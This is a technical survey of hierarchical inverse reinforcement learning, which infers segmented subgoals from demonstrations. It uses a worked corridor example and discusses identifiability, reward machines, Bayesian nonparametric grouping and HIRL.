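# Hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning for inferring event-level goals from demonstrations

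## Demonstrations, rewards, subgoals and named events

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be good or nearly good. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives two early uses: predicting taxi drivers' routes, and teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres after inferring an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight. The largest application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a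 route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

The classical methods look for one reward function that covers the whole demonstration. Long activities often involve several goals in turn, so hierarchical IRL divides a demonstration into stretches and infers a goal or reward for each. People also divide activity when they talk about it, for example by saying that someone fetched a key, then tried a door. These two ways of dividing the same behaviour need not agree, and it is an open question when either one can correct the other.

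### A walk along a corridor

A small invented example illustrates most of the difficulty. A corridor has cells numbered from 0, with a shelf at cell 2, a key at cell 4 and a door at cell 6. A person walks from cell 0 to cell 6 and back to cell 2, one cell per move, for a total of ten moves. A verbal account of the walk is "she took the key, checked the door and went to the shelf."

The record holds only her position, which runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2. It doesn't show her picking up a key or trying a handle. She is at the key's cell after the fourth and eighth moves, and at the shelf's cell after the second and tenth, so her presence at a cell is not enough to show that she came for what was there. The path also turns only once, although the account has three events.

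The example assumes that at each step she has a current subgoal, and that she moves towards it with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1.

### States, actions and noisy choices

Most IRL methods describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$ (in the corridor, the cells);
- a set of actions $A$ (one step left, one step right);
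- a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R$, which attaches a number to each state, or to each state and action;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward $k$ steps away count only $\gamma^k$ times its face value.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Primitive actions are the smallest actions in the record, such as one grid move or one motor command. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In the usual IRL problem, the analyst has everything in the list except the reward, plus a demonstration, a sequence of states and primitive actions.

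To connect rewards with actions, the analyst computes how good each action is in the long run. The optimal action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from then on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

An ideal agent would always pick the action with the highest value. Real demonstrators do not, and a model that gives every other action zero probability would break down at the first slip. The common remedy is the Boltzmann policy, also known as the softmax policy:

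$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\{\beta Q(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{\beta Q(s,a')\}}.$$

When $\beta$ is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action almost every time. With two actions, the odds of the better one are $\exp(\beta\,\Delta Q)$, where $\Delta Q$ is the gap between their values. In the corridor example the better action has probability 0.9, or odds of nine to one, so $\beta\,\Delta Q = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If the walker's only reward were a discounted prize at her subgoal, $\Delta Q$ would shrink with distance and she would choose the worse action more often when far away. The example leaves out this effect and uses 0.9 everywhere.

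The parameter $\beta$ is a somewhat unreliable measure of an agent's competence. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) point out that action values grow in proportion to the reward, so a larger reward makes the modelled agent look more competent even though the task is no easier. Arora and Doshi also use different notation, dividing by $\beta$ where the formula above multiplies. They say that a lower $\beta$ means more exploratory action, but in their formula it means less.

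The noise can also be interpreted in more than one way. In the Bayesian method that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, it represents errors by an agent who is trying to optimise, so a single step backwards in the corridor is a mistake. Economists who study dynamic choice usually assume that the person makes no errors and responds to passing preferences that the analyst cannot see, so she briefly had a reason to step back. Rawat and Rust show that, with a suitable distribution for those hidden preferences, the economists' assumption leads to the same softmax formula. The values inside the formula differ, because a smooth "soft" maximum replaces the hard one in the equation for $Q$.

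### Inferring the reward

Given a candidate reward $R$, the Boltzmann policy assigns a probability to every action in the demonstration. Multiplying these gives the likelihood:

$$P(D|R) = \prod_t \pi_R(a_t|s_t).$$

Maximum-likelihood IRL picks the reward that makes this product largest. The algorithm guesses a reward, solves the MDP to get the action values, compares the predicted behaviour with the recorded behaviour, adjusts the guess and repeats. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the method uses the soft values, the adjustment to each feature's weight is the feature's discounted total in the demonstration minus the total predicted under the current reward. If the demonstrator spends more time near the door than predicted, the weight on being near the door goes up.

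Bayesian IRL keeps a whole distribution over rewards and so does not have to settle on one. It starts from a prior $P(R)$, which states how plausible each reward was before anyone saw the behaviour, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(R|D) \propto P(D|R)\,P(R).$$

The space of reward functions is usually too large to calculate the posterior distribution exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm samples from it with a random walk. Sampling has the advantage of preserving alternative explanations of the demonstrations, which always exist because many different reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour.

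The standard argument for inferring rewards, which Arora and Doshi repeat, is that they transfer better than policies, though copying a policy is simpler. A small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still specifies what the agent was after. If a cabinet blocks cell 3, somebody who knows that the walker wants to reach the shelf can look for another route for her, but knowing only that she steps left at cell 5 doesn't help.

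### Why one fixed reward fails

The walker steps right from cells 3, 4 and 5 on her way out and left from the same cells on her way back. A fixed reward that depends only on position and action produces one policy, with one set of action probabilities for each cell. This policy has to account for both directions, so the best it can do in these cells is an even split between left and right. A single-reward model therefore describes a purposeful walk as random movement in the middle of the corridor.

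Šošić and colleagues make the general point that an agent whose objective has stayed the same has no incentive to act differently when it returns to a state, so a fixed-reward model can only treat a change in its action there as suboptimal behaviour. The problem is not limited to corridors. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) give the examples of a mouse in a labyrinth that alternates between seeking water and returning home, and a robot arm that reaches, grasps and places within one demonstration. A single reward function blends these goals together.

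The analyst can keep the single reward and enlarge the state. If the state included whether the walker had already visited the door, cell 5 before the visit and cell 5 after it would be different states, and one policy could step right in the first and left in the second. This works well if the analyst knows beforehand which facts to include, but every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states.

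Hierarchical methods usually leave the state alone and let the goal change. The simplest version uses subgoals, each with a reward that the agent gets at one state only:

$$R_g(s) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } s = g,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $g$ is the subgoal and $C$ a positive constant. The account of the corridor suggests the sequence 4, 6, 2. Someone who saw only the turn might propose 6, 2. This form of reward looks crude, but Šošić and colleagues argue that it costs little in expressive power, because a model with no upper limit on the number of subgoals can build complicated behaviour by combining simple ones.

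Other methods allow a full reward function for each phase. Sheng and colleagues assume $K$ reward functions and a hidden index, the intention, that determines which one governs the current step. The analyst must then infer both the rewards and the index at every step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) includes a more limited variant that takes a demonstration already cut into parts, assumes that the agent behaves optimally only within the states each part covers, and estimates a separate reward for each part. In all of these methods, a segment is a run of consecutive steps under the same subgoal or intention, and a boundary is the step at which one segment gives way to the next.

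### Options

Another tradition divides behaviour into routines, with no need to mention what the routines are for. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the option, an action that extends over time. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, which lists the states where the option may start;
- a policy, which selects actions while the option is running;
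- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

Their example is opening a door. The option can start wherever there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it ends when the door is open. A primitive action is also an option that always ends after one step. In the corridor, "walk to the door" could be an option that can start in any cell before the door, steps right and ends at cell 6.

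This definition doesn't require a reward, but many methods for discovering options attach one. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this option reward, which is internal to the agent, from the environment's reward. For instance, a robot might receive an option reward for reaching a doorway even though the environment rewards it only for delivering a parcel on the other side.

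Options matter for IRL because people rely on routines. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the Boltzmann rule to the choice of option, with the probability of option $o$ proportional to $\exp\{\beta Q(s,o)\}$, and assumes that the analyst sees the individual actions but not the options behind them. Its rationale is that a person with limited ability to plan may take a familiar option that suits the problem fairly well, even when a better course exists. For example, a commuter may follow the usual route to the station on a day when a side street would be quicker. A model without options may have to explain this as a preference for the longer route.

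### Rewards, policies and events

A boundary might mark a change of reward, a change of policy, or the edge of an event that a person would name, and these are easy to confuse. A change of reward is a change in what the agent is pursuing, while a change of policy is a change in the rule that maps states to actions.

The policy can change while the reward stays the same. A person who wants only to get through a door will reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and each of these could be a separate routine serving the same goal. Sutton and colleagues note that when an agent follows options lasting several steps, its action depends on which option is running as well as on the current state. Two different actions in the same state therefore don't prove that the goal has changed. *HIRL* (2016) similarly distinguishes finding options from inferring local rewards for sub-tasks, and compares this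 to the difference between copying a policy and inferring a reward.

Conversely, a reward can change without immediately changing the action, since the new goal may lie in the same direction as the old one. If the walker's first subgoal was the key and her second was the door, she stepped to the right both before and after her subgoal changed.

A named event is a unit of activity that a person picks out in words, and it may match either kind of change or neither. "Checked the door" implies a purpose and perhaps a result, and a list of positions contains neither. Granularity, or how finely an activity is divided, is also partly up to the speaker. One could call the entire walk "getting ready to lock up", or split "took the key" into reaching for it and lifting it off the hook, and the walk itself would be the same. A mismatch between inferred segments and named events is therefore not automatically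 an error in either. A score for how well their boundaries agree means little until the analyst has decided whether the segments were supposed to capture named events or one of the two kinds of change.

### Description, narration and narrative

Verbal accounts differ in how much information they give about order and timing. A description is an ordered list of step names supplied with a demonstration, without time stamps. For the corridor, it would be "take key, check door, go to shelf". *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) pairs unsegmented demonstrations with descriptions such as "collect wood, craft boat, go across river". The learner is not given the meaning of any term at the start, but the order helps because whatever "craft boat" refers to should come after the wood is collected. The learner still has to infer where one step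 ends and the next begins.

Narration is speech or text that someone produces during the activity, roughly in time with it. The walker might say "I'll just get the key" as she passes cell 3, and "right, that's locked" a moment after she turns back from the door. Each remark corresponds only loosely to a stretch of the record, because people announce some things early and comment on others late. They also talk about things they are not doing.

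A narrative is a prose account that may omit, merge or reorder events. "She went to the shelf once she was sure the door was locked; she had picked up the key on the way" gives the events in reverse order. "She checked the door and went to the shelf" leaves out the key but could still be an honest account of the same ten moves.

The corridor account lists three events in order, without times. If the analyst trusts that it is complete and correctly ordered, it can be treated as a description. If a witness gave the same account a week later, it would be safer to treat it as a narrative and infer any missing or misplaced events along with the subgoals.

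## What can be recovered in principle

An algorithm that divides a demonstration into events might miss one described in the verbal account because the algorithm is poor or has too little data. It might also miss the event because the event left no trace in the record, in which case a better algorithm would not help. Theoretical work separates these cases by assuming a correct model of the agent and unlimited data, then working out what would still be uncertain.

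### Many rewards for one policy

Even when an agent has a single, unchanging reward, many candidate rewards can explain its behaviour. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that a reward of zero everywhere can explain any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a less artificial example in which an agent who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

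Assuming a noisy agent rules out the zero reward, since somebody with nothing to gain would choose at random and the walker does not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains. They assume a maximum-entropy agent, who values reward and also a certain amount of randomness in her own choices. Her best policy is the softmax policy with soft values inside it. Given such a policy $\pi$, the analyst can pick any function $v$ that attaches a number to each state, and the reward

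$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

will make $\pi$ optimal, with $v(s)$ as the long-run value of being in state $s$. The function $v$ stays open because an action's value combines what it pays now with what it leads to, and the policy reveals only how these totals compare.

In a corridor of seven cells with two actions in each, the reward consists of 14 numbers. The policy supplies seven numbers, one probability per cell, which leaves seven degrees of freedom in the reward. Suppose a walker wants only to reach the door. Setting $v$ to zero gives a different reward, under which she enjoys each step for its own sake and never looks ahead, but she walks in the same way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving the equivalent result for economists' models of choice in 2002.

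Watching the agent under different conditions can separate present from future rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. But *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes environments whose states are made up of several variables and in which no number of experts is enough. As a remedy, it suggests restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features.

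### Letting the reward change

A fixed reward is sometimes easier to find when the task has a known end. A walker with ten moves left may behave differently from a walker with one move left, so each time step adds new equations for the same reward. Cao and colleagues show that these equations can determine a fixed reward up to a constant if the analyst knows the whole policy and the value of the final state, and the environment allows enough variety of movement.

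In the corridor, the conditions hold for any walk of seven or more moves if the walker can stay in place for a move by bumping into the wall at cell 0. If every move must change her cell, she alternates between even and odd cells. A bonus for standing on even cells would then add the same total reward to every route of a given length, so her behaviour could never reveal it.

All of this assumes that the reward stays the same. If it may change at every step, the analyst can choose a separate function $v_t$ for each step, and every choice gives a valid sequence of rewards. For ten moves, there are 140 unknown reward values and only 70 probabilities to determine them, which leaves 70 values free. Most valid sequences change at every step, even if the walker's real reward never did.

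More demonstrations of the same kind do not remove this ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. But their error measure discounts changes in the weights that barely affect the fit, so the theorem guarantees a good estimate only of what behaviour can reveal about the reward.

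### The sequence with the fewest switches

Shehab and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by choosing a reward sequence that changes as few times as possible among all those that would produce the observed policy. They assume a finite set of states and actions, a known end time, known transition probabilities and a maximum-entropy agent. They also assume the analyst knows the agent's full policy, meaning the probability of every action in every state at every time step.

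Their algorithm works backwards:

1. Starting from the end, it finds the longest final stretch that one fixed reward could explain. Testing a proposed stretch means checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution, and bisection finds the point where solutions run out.
2. It places a switch at the start of that stretch and treats this point as the new end.
3. It repeats the search until it reaches the first time step.

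The paper proves that this greedy method finds the smallest possible number of switches, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Greedy choices add no extra switches because a reward that explains a long stretch also explains any part of it. The proof also requires that the rewards chosen for later segments not make earlier segments harder to explain. The published argument for this changes the reward only at a segment's last step, even though the reward is supposed to be constant within a segment. The claim still holds, because a matching adjustment at every step of the segment keeps the reward constant.

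The guarantee covers only the number of switches, so their positions can remain uncertain. When several solutions tie, the algorithm returns the earliest possible time for each switch.

It also starts from a policy, whereas demonstrations are only samples from one. Shehab and colleagues simulated 50-step tasks on a five-by-five grid, with five reward switches at random times. The algorithm found all five switches from the true policy and from 8 million demonstrations, but averaged 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. It never found too many, because when the policy is uncertain, a simpler sequence of rewards is enough to fit it. The direction of the error is therefore predictable, but these samples are very large for a grid with 25 cells.

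Preferring the fewest switches also assumes that the agent pursues one goal for a while and then changes abruptly. If her interest in something grew gradually, the method would count a switch at every step. It also penalizes returning to an old goal as much as adopting a new one. Finally, it assumes that switches happen at fixed time steps, so the reward at step 20 is the same in every demonstration. A walker who changes her goal on reaching the key would violate this assumption whenever she took longer to get there.

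The assumed agent also plans for all her future rewards from the start. Shehab and colleagues describe an agent who explores, becomes thirsty and then heads for water, but in their equations she knows from the first step when she will be thirsty.

### The corridor from demonstrations alone

The corridor walk is short enough for the analyst to examine every segmentation. Its ten moves have nine gaps between them, and each gap may or may not hold a boundary, so there are $2^9 = 512$ segmentations, of which $\binom{9}{2} = 36$ have three segments. The analyst gives each segment a subgoal and scores each move 0.9 if it goes towards the subgoal and 0.1 if it goes away.

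| Explanation | Segments | Moves towards | Moves away | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.00005 |
| door, shelf | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.35 |
| key, door, shelf | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0.35 |
| door, key, shelf | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0.35 |
| the next cell, every time | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.35 |

The turn at the door is easy to find because adding a boundary there raises the likelihood by a factor of $9^4 = 6{,}561$, and moving that boundary one step in either direction divides the likelihood by nine. But the goal sequences "door, shelf" and "key, door, shelf" have the same likelihood, $0.9^{10}$, because the key lies on the way to the door.

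Of the 512 segmentations, the 256 with a boundary at the turn can all reach this score. Even if the analyst allows only the three landmarks as subgoals and requires that the walker reached each one, eight explanations remain. She may or may not have come for the shelf on the way out, for the key on the way out, or for the key on the way back. The order of the key and the door is also undetermined.

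Any penalty on extra segments therefore removes the key from the inferred subgoals. If the prior makes each additional segment half as probable, "door, shelf" starts out twice as probable as "key, door, shelf", and observing the walk doesn't change that ratio. Even an analyst who knew that the key was a subgoal would still have trouble placing the segment boundary, because the likelihood is the same whether the walker switched subgoals after the first, second, third or fourth move.

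Repeating the walk from cell 0 doesn't help, because she can reach only cells 0 to 3 before she gets to the key, and in those cells both the key and the door are to her right. Starting her at cell 5 would help, because she should step left if she wants the key first and right if she wants the door. Her first move would favour one explanation by nine to one.

A richer record would also reveal that the key is a subgoal. Suppose the state includes whether she has the key in hand, and at cell 4 she can step left, step right or grasp the key. If the key is her subgoal, she grasps it with probability 0.9. If she wants only the door, she steps right with probability 0.9 and the other two actions share the remaining 0.1 equally, so she grasps the key with probability 0.05. Seeing her grasp it therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "key, door, shelf" by 18, which would easily outweigh the penalty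 of one half. The new entry also dates the event to her first visit to cell 4.

The grasp matters as well as the entry. If the key jumped into her hand as she passed, the record would show when she got it, but that record would be equally likely under both explanations, so the analyst couldn't use it to tell whether she wanted the key.

### When a boundary is visible

A boundary between two goals can be detected only if the goals lead to different action probabilities in states that the agent visits, or if the recorded state itself changes at the boundary. For example, a walker who makes fewer mistakes as she nears her subgoal might reveal that the key was a subgoal by making more mistakes again just after cell 4, although an analyst would need many walks to notice.

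Reward machines formalize this condition. A reward machine represents a multi-stage task as a set of nodes, one for each stage, with rules that set the reward and determine which events move the agent from one node to another. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) prove that if an agent acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. Their algorithm collects all such pairs of histories and looks for the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different nodes.

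The algorithm needs the agent's policy after every history up to a certain length. A length equal to the number of states times the square of the maximum number of nodes is always sufficient. This length is 256 for a patrol of four rooms on a 16-cell grid with four nodes, although histories of length six were enough in the experiment. The recovered machine is guaranteed to produce the same policy as the true one.

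Two machines can be consistent with the same behaviour and still represent different tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 forever, and if it breaks the rule, it receives no reward from then on. In both cases it has no further reason to prefer any action, so it acts at random. The algorithm found more than 1,000 four-node machines consistent with this behaviour. When limited to three nodes, it found a machine that merges success and failure into a single stage, although anyone describing the task would surely distinguish them.

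These experiments also gave the learner the event labels, such as which cells belong to room A. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) inferred the labels together with the reward machine. Their warehouse robot travels back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. With histories of length three, more than 150,000 models fitted the robot's policy. At length nine, only 12 remained, and they differed only in the names of their parts.

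This is a strong result, though it assumes discrete states and a known policy for every history. The learner puts the pickup cell in a group of its own, but it cannot infer the label "pickup" from the behaviour, which matters for comparisons with language.

### Choosing the number of segments

Likelihood alone cannot determine how many segments a demonstration has. Jiang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) that one routine for a whole demonstration and a new routine at every step can both reproduce the data perfectly. The last row of the corridor table uses a new routine at every step, and its ten segments have the same likelihood as two segments.

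When the agent makes mistakes, extra segments improve the fit. Suppose the walker had stepped back from cell 3 to cell 2 on her way out and then carried on. "Door, shelf" gives the backward step a probability of 0.1. Giving that step its own segment, as though she had briefly wanted the shelf, raises the probability to 0.9. Allowing more segments never lowers the best achievable likelihood, and neither does increasing $K$, the number of reward functions in a switching model. Better computation doesn't change this. Sheng and colleagues prove that the fitting problem for their model splits exactly into a separate reward problem for each intention. This avoids an approximation, but an exactly computed fit can still tie with another.

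The analyst therefore has to bring in a preference from outside the demonstration. One option is to count switches. Jiang and colleagues instead use compression, looking for routines that fit the data well and take few bits to list. They calculate the number of bits by multiplying the average number of routines per demonstration by the entropy of the routines' distribution, which is the average number of bits needed to specify one routine. For the corridor walk alone, "door, shelf" takes 2 bits, "key, door, shelf" takes about 4.8, and listing every step as "left" or "right" takes about 9.7, so this preference also leaves out the key.

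The measure doesn't include the length of the routines' descriptions, so a single elaborate routine for the whole walk would add nothing to it. Jiang and colleagues rely on neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions to limit this. They also found that training had trouble moving away from one-step routines, so they required each routine to last at least three steps during training, which is longer than the two-step walk from the key to the door.

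For goals that grow and fade, Shehab and colleagues offer an alternative to their fewest-switches algorithm. They treat the reward at each step as a mixture of a few reward maps, with weights that may vary freely over time, and look for the smallest number of maps that explains the policy. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they solve an easier convex problem instead. In a simulation where an agent's interest in home and water drifted at random, the method recovered both maps, but only after the researchers aligned its output with the true maps. They had to do this because infinitely many sets of maps can produce the same mixtures. An analyst without the true maps would still have to decide which mixtures to call goals.

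## Inferring subgoals in simulated tasks

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) presents an early method for dividing demonstrations by goal. The method uses a prior over ways of grouping the recorded moves, and this prior favors groupings with few goals. "Nonparametric" means that the analyst doesn't fix the number of subgoals in advance. Michini and How tested the method on simulated agents, whose true subgoals they knew because they had chosen them.

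### Grouping moves by subgoal

The method puts every recorded move, meaning a state and the action taken there, into a group. Each group has one subgoal, with a reward at a single state, and the Boltzmann policy gives the probability of each move under its group's subgoal. The prior over groupings is the Chinese restaurant process. The name comes from an imaginary restaurant where new customers tend to join crowded tables but sometimes start a new one. If $z_i$ is the group of the $i$th move, then

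$$P(z_i = j \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n_j}{i-1+\eta} & \text{for an existing group } j,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\eta}{i-1+\eta} & \text{for a new group,}\end{cases}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of earlier moves in group $j$ and $\eta$ controls how readily new groups form.

This prior favours a few large groups. In the corridor with $\eta = 1$, one grouping puts the six outward moves in one group and the four return moves in another. A second grouping also splits the outward moves, making the first four a separate walk to the key. The first grouping is 20 times as probable under the prior, so the key is again lost as a subgoal, as it was under a penalty on extra segments.

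There are usually too many groupings to score them all. Michini and How therefore use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed:

1. The algorithm solves the MDP once for each candidate subgoal. The candidates are the states that the demonstrator visited.
2. It starts with all the moves in one group.
3. For each group, it draws a subgoal with probability proportional to $P(g)\prod_i \pi(a_i|s_i,g)$, where the product covers the moves in that group.
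4. For each move, it draws a group. An existing group's weight is its size, not counting this move, times the move's probability under the group's subgoal. A new group has $\eta$ in place of a size and draws its subgoal from the prior.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 many times and reports the combination of groups and subgoals that comes up most often.

Step 3 in the original paper has a sum where Bayes' rule requires a product. Šošić and colleagues give the product in their account of the method.

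Suppose the three landmarks in the corridor are equally probable subgoals, and the sampler has put the outward moves in a "door" group and the return moves in a "shelf" group. It reconsiders the fourth move, from cell 3 to cell 4, by first removing it, which leaves five moves in the door group and four in the shelf group. The weights are $5 \times 0.9 = 4.5$ for the door, $4 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ for the shelf and about 0.6 for a new group, so the move returns to the door group about 81 per cent of the time.

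Using only visited states as candidates saves computation, but it assumes that the demonstrator reached every subgoal. If the walker had set out for the door and turned back at cell 5 because her phone rang, the method could not infer the door as a subgoal.

### The first simulations

Michini and How tested the method on a grid of 400 cells with walls, where a chosen move succeeded with probability 0.7. In the first experiment, a simulated agent headed for three subgoals in turn, always choosing the best action. After 100 rounds of sampling, the most frequent subgoal locations were the three true ones. The subgoal labels of individual moves had not settled where the right subgoal was ambiguous, so the experiment did not recover all the boundaries between subgoals.

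Another experiment used five demonstrations of a loop that visited four subgoals and ended where it began. The method found all four. As expected, three single-reward methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's, failed to converge because the agent's reward changed along the way.

In both experiments, the simulated agent pursued one location at a time. The results show that the sampler can find such subgoals when they exist, but because the simulations assume this structure, they can't show whether people's goals have the same form. A person may want to reach the door quietly or before six o'clock, and a grid location alone can't represent either goal.

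A third experiment departed from the subgoal assumption by giving the agent a single reward based on its distances from six places. With five demonstrations of 15 moves each, the subgoal method predicted the agent's actions about as well as the three single-reward methods. It took longer to prepare (15.3 seconds, compared with less than 0.6 for the others), but each round was faster (0.21 seconds, compared with 1.16 to 3.27).

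The amount of preparation grows with the number of distinct states visited, and Arora and Doshi note that calculating the likelihood takes a lot of computation for large state spaces and long demonstrations. Michini and colleagues later compared the recorded actions with those of an existing controller, so they did not have to divide continuous movement into cells.

### What goes wrong without order

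The Chinese restaurant process ignores the order of the moves. Michini and How present this as an advantage, because loops need no special treatment and the result doesn't depend on where a demonstration starts. But it also means the moves in a group don't have to be consecutive, so the groups may not form segments.

The walker's first two moves lead towards both the shelf and the door. Assigning them to the shelf group instead of the door group still leaves one group of six and one of four, and every move still has probability 0.9. The method therefore scores the two explanations equally, even though in one of them she heads for the shelf, walks past it to the door and then comes back.

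Mistakes cause more trouble. Suppose again that she steps back from cell 3 to cell 2 on her way out, making twelve moves in all. Seven of the other moves belong to the door group and four to the shelf group. The backward step has a weight of $7 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ for the door and $4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$ for the shelf, so the sampler is about five times as likely to assign it to the shelf, and a mistake on the way to the door is usually grouped with the return journey.

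Šošić and colleagues point out that the method also cannot sensibly predict behaviour in new situations. It estimates the current subgoal from the group sizes alone, so it would give the door a probability of roughly 60 per cent and the shelf 40 per cent in every cell of the corridor. In later work, Michini and colleagues ordered the inferred subgoals after sampling had finished. This can produce a usable plan, but it happens too late to correct the grouping and doesn't work for demonstrations that are not aligned with one another.

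### Adding space and time

Šošić and colleagues changed both the likelihood and the prior. The original likelihood favours some subgoals because of the layout of the environment. In a simulated grid where the agent moved straight up, it gave high probability to the upper corners, which were well off the agent's path. An agent at a wall bounces back into the same cell, so a reward placed there would pay out often and make every action look valuable. The new likelihood compares each action only with the alternatives in the same state:

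$$Q^{\bullet}(s,a|g) = \frac{Q^*(s,a|g) - \min_{a'} Q^*(s,a'|g)}{\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a'|g) - \min_{a'} Q^*(s,a'|g)}.$$

The best action now scores 1 and the worst scores 0, whatever the size of the reward. In the corridor, setting $\beta = \ln 9$ gives the better of the two actions a probability of 0.9 at any distance from the subgoal, as the example assumed. The change also makes it easier to infer subgoals beyond the end of the recorded path.

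For the prior, they use a distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process, in which items link to one another, with closer items more likely to link. All the items in a connected chain share a subgoal. There are two versions:

- In the spatial version, the items are states, and the distance between two states is the expected number of steps from one to the other. Each state has a single subgoal, which suits an agent whose policy never changes.
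- In the temporal version, the items are recorded moves, and the distance is the time between them. The same state can have different subgoals on different visits.

The corridor needs the temporal version, because the walker comes back through the same cells. If the weight of a link halves with each step of separation, the prior weight of a group is the sum of its links to the move in question. For the backward step at cell 3, leaving aside the chance of a new group, the two priors compare as follows:

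| Prior | Weight for door | Weight for shelf | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes only | 7 × 0.1 = 0.70 | 4 × 0.9 = 3.60 | shelf, about 5 to 1 |
| Closeness in time | 1.81 × 0.1 = 0.18 | 0.059 × 0.9 = 0.053 | door, about 3.4 to 1 |

The temporal version treats the stumble as a mistake because the moves just before and after it were towards the door. A longer detour could still outweigh the moves around it and become its own segment.

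Šošić and colleagues tested the spatial version in randomly generated environments with 100 states and 10 actions. Each demonstration had ten steps, and the agent chose a suboptimal action 10 per cent of the time. They measured how much less long-run reward the reconstructed policy earned than the best policy, averaged over 100 runs. When only a few states carried rewards, both the original method and the spatial version learned more from a few demonstrations than single-reward methods did. When many states carried rewards, the original method did much worse, while the spatial version still outperformed every alternative. Adding spatial information only after inferring the subgoals helped less than using it throughout.

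The method predicts behaviour impressively well in the task with many rewarded states, but this result weakens the case for treating the inferred subgoals as real goals, because the agent's reward did not consist of a few subgoals. In the extreme case, the spatial version can give every state its own subgoal and reproduce any fixed policy that is optimal for some reward. Accurately predicting a person's actions would therefore not show that she had the subgoals in the model.

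The researchers tested the temporal version on eight motions of a real robot arm, which a person had guided by hand. They labelled the true subgoal at every moment themselves and measured its distance from the inferred one. The median error was on average more than 70 per cent lower than the original method's, and in most cases it was about one centimetre, the width of a grid cell.

This comparison measures subgoal locations and provides little evidence about boundaries. Errors rose sharply where the labels changed, which Šošić and colleagues attribute partly to those moments being subjective to label. They chose the median because it is barely affected by such peaks. The new method combined the new likelihood with the new prior, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from temporal order.

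In another simulation, the spatial version next queried the demonstrator about the state where its predictions were least certain. It learned faster this way than when it chose states at random. Similarly, in the walker example, a walk from cell 5 is more informative than another walk from cell 0.

### Finding changes in motion first

*HIRL*, by Krishnan and colleagues, divides the demonstrations before inferring any rewards. It looks for changes in the way the agent moves, on the assumption that important events in physical tasks, such as touching an object, often coincide with them. The procedure has five steps:

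1. It slides a short window along each demonstration and sorts the windows into clusters of similar motion. Within a cluster, a linear rule approximately predicts the next state from the present one.
2. It marks a transition wherever the best-fitting cluster changes.
3. It clusters the transitions from all the demonstrations by state and time. Each resulting cluster marks out a region that serves as a subgoal.
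4. It adds a vector of zeros and ones to the state to record which regions the agent has reached. An entry can change to 1 only after the one before it has done so.
5. It applies maximum-entropy IRL to the enlarged state, and a reinforcement learner then practises the task with the inferred reward.

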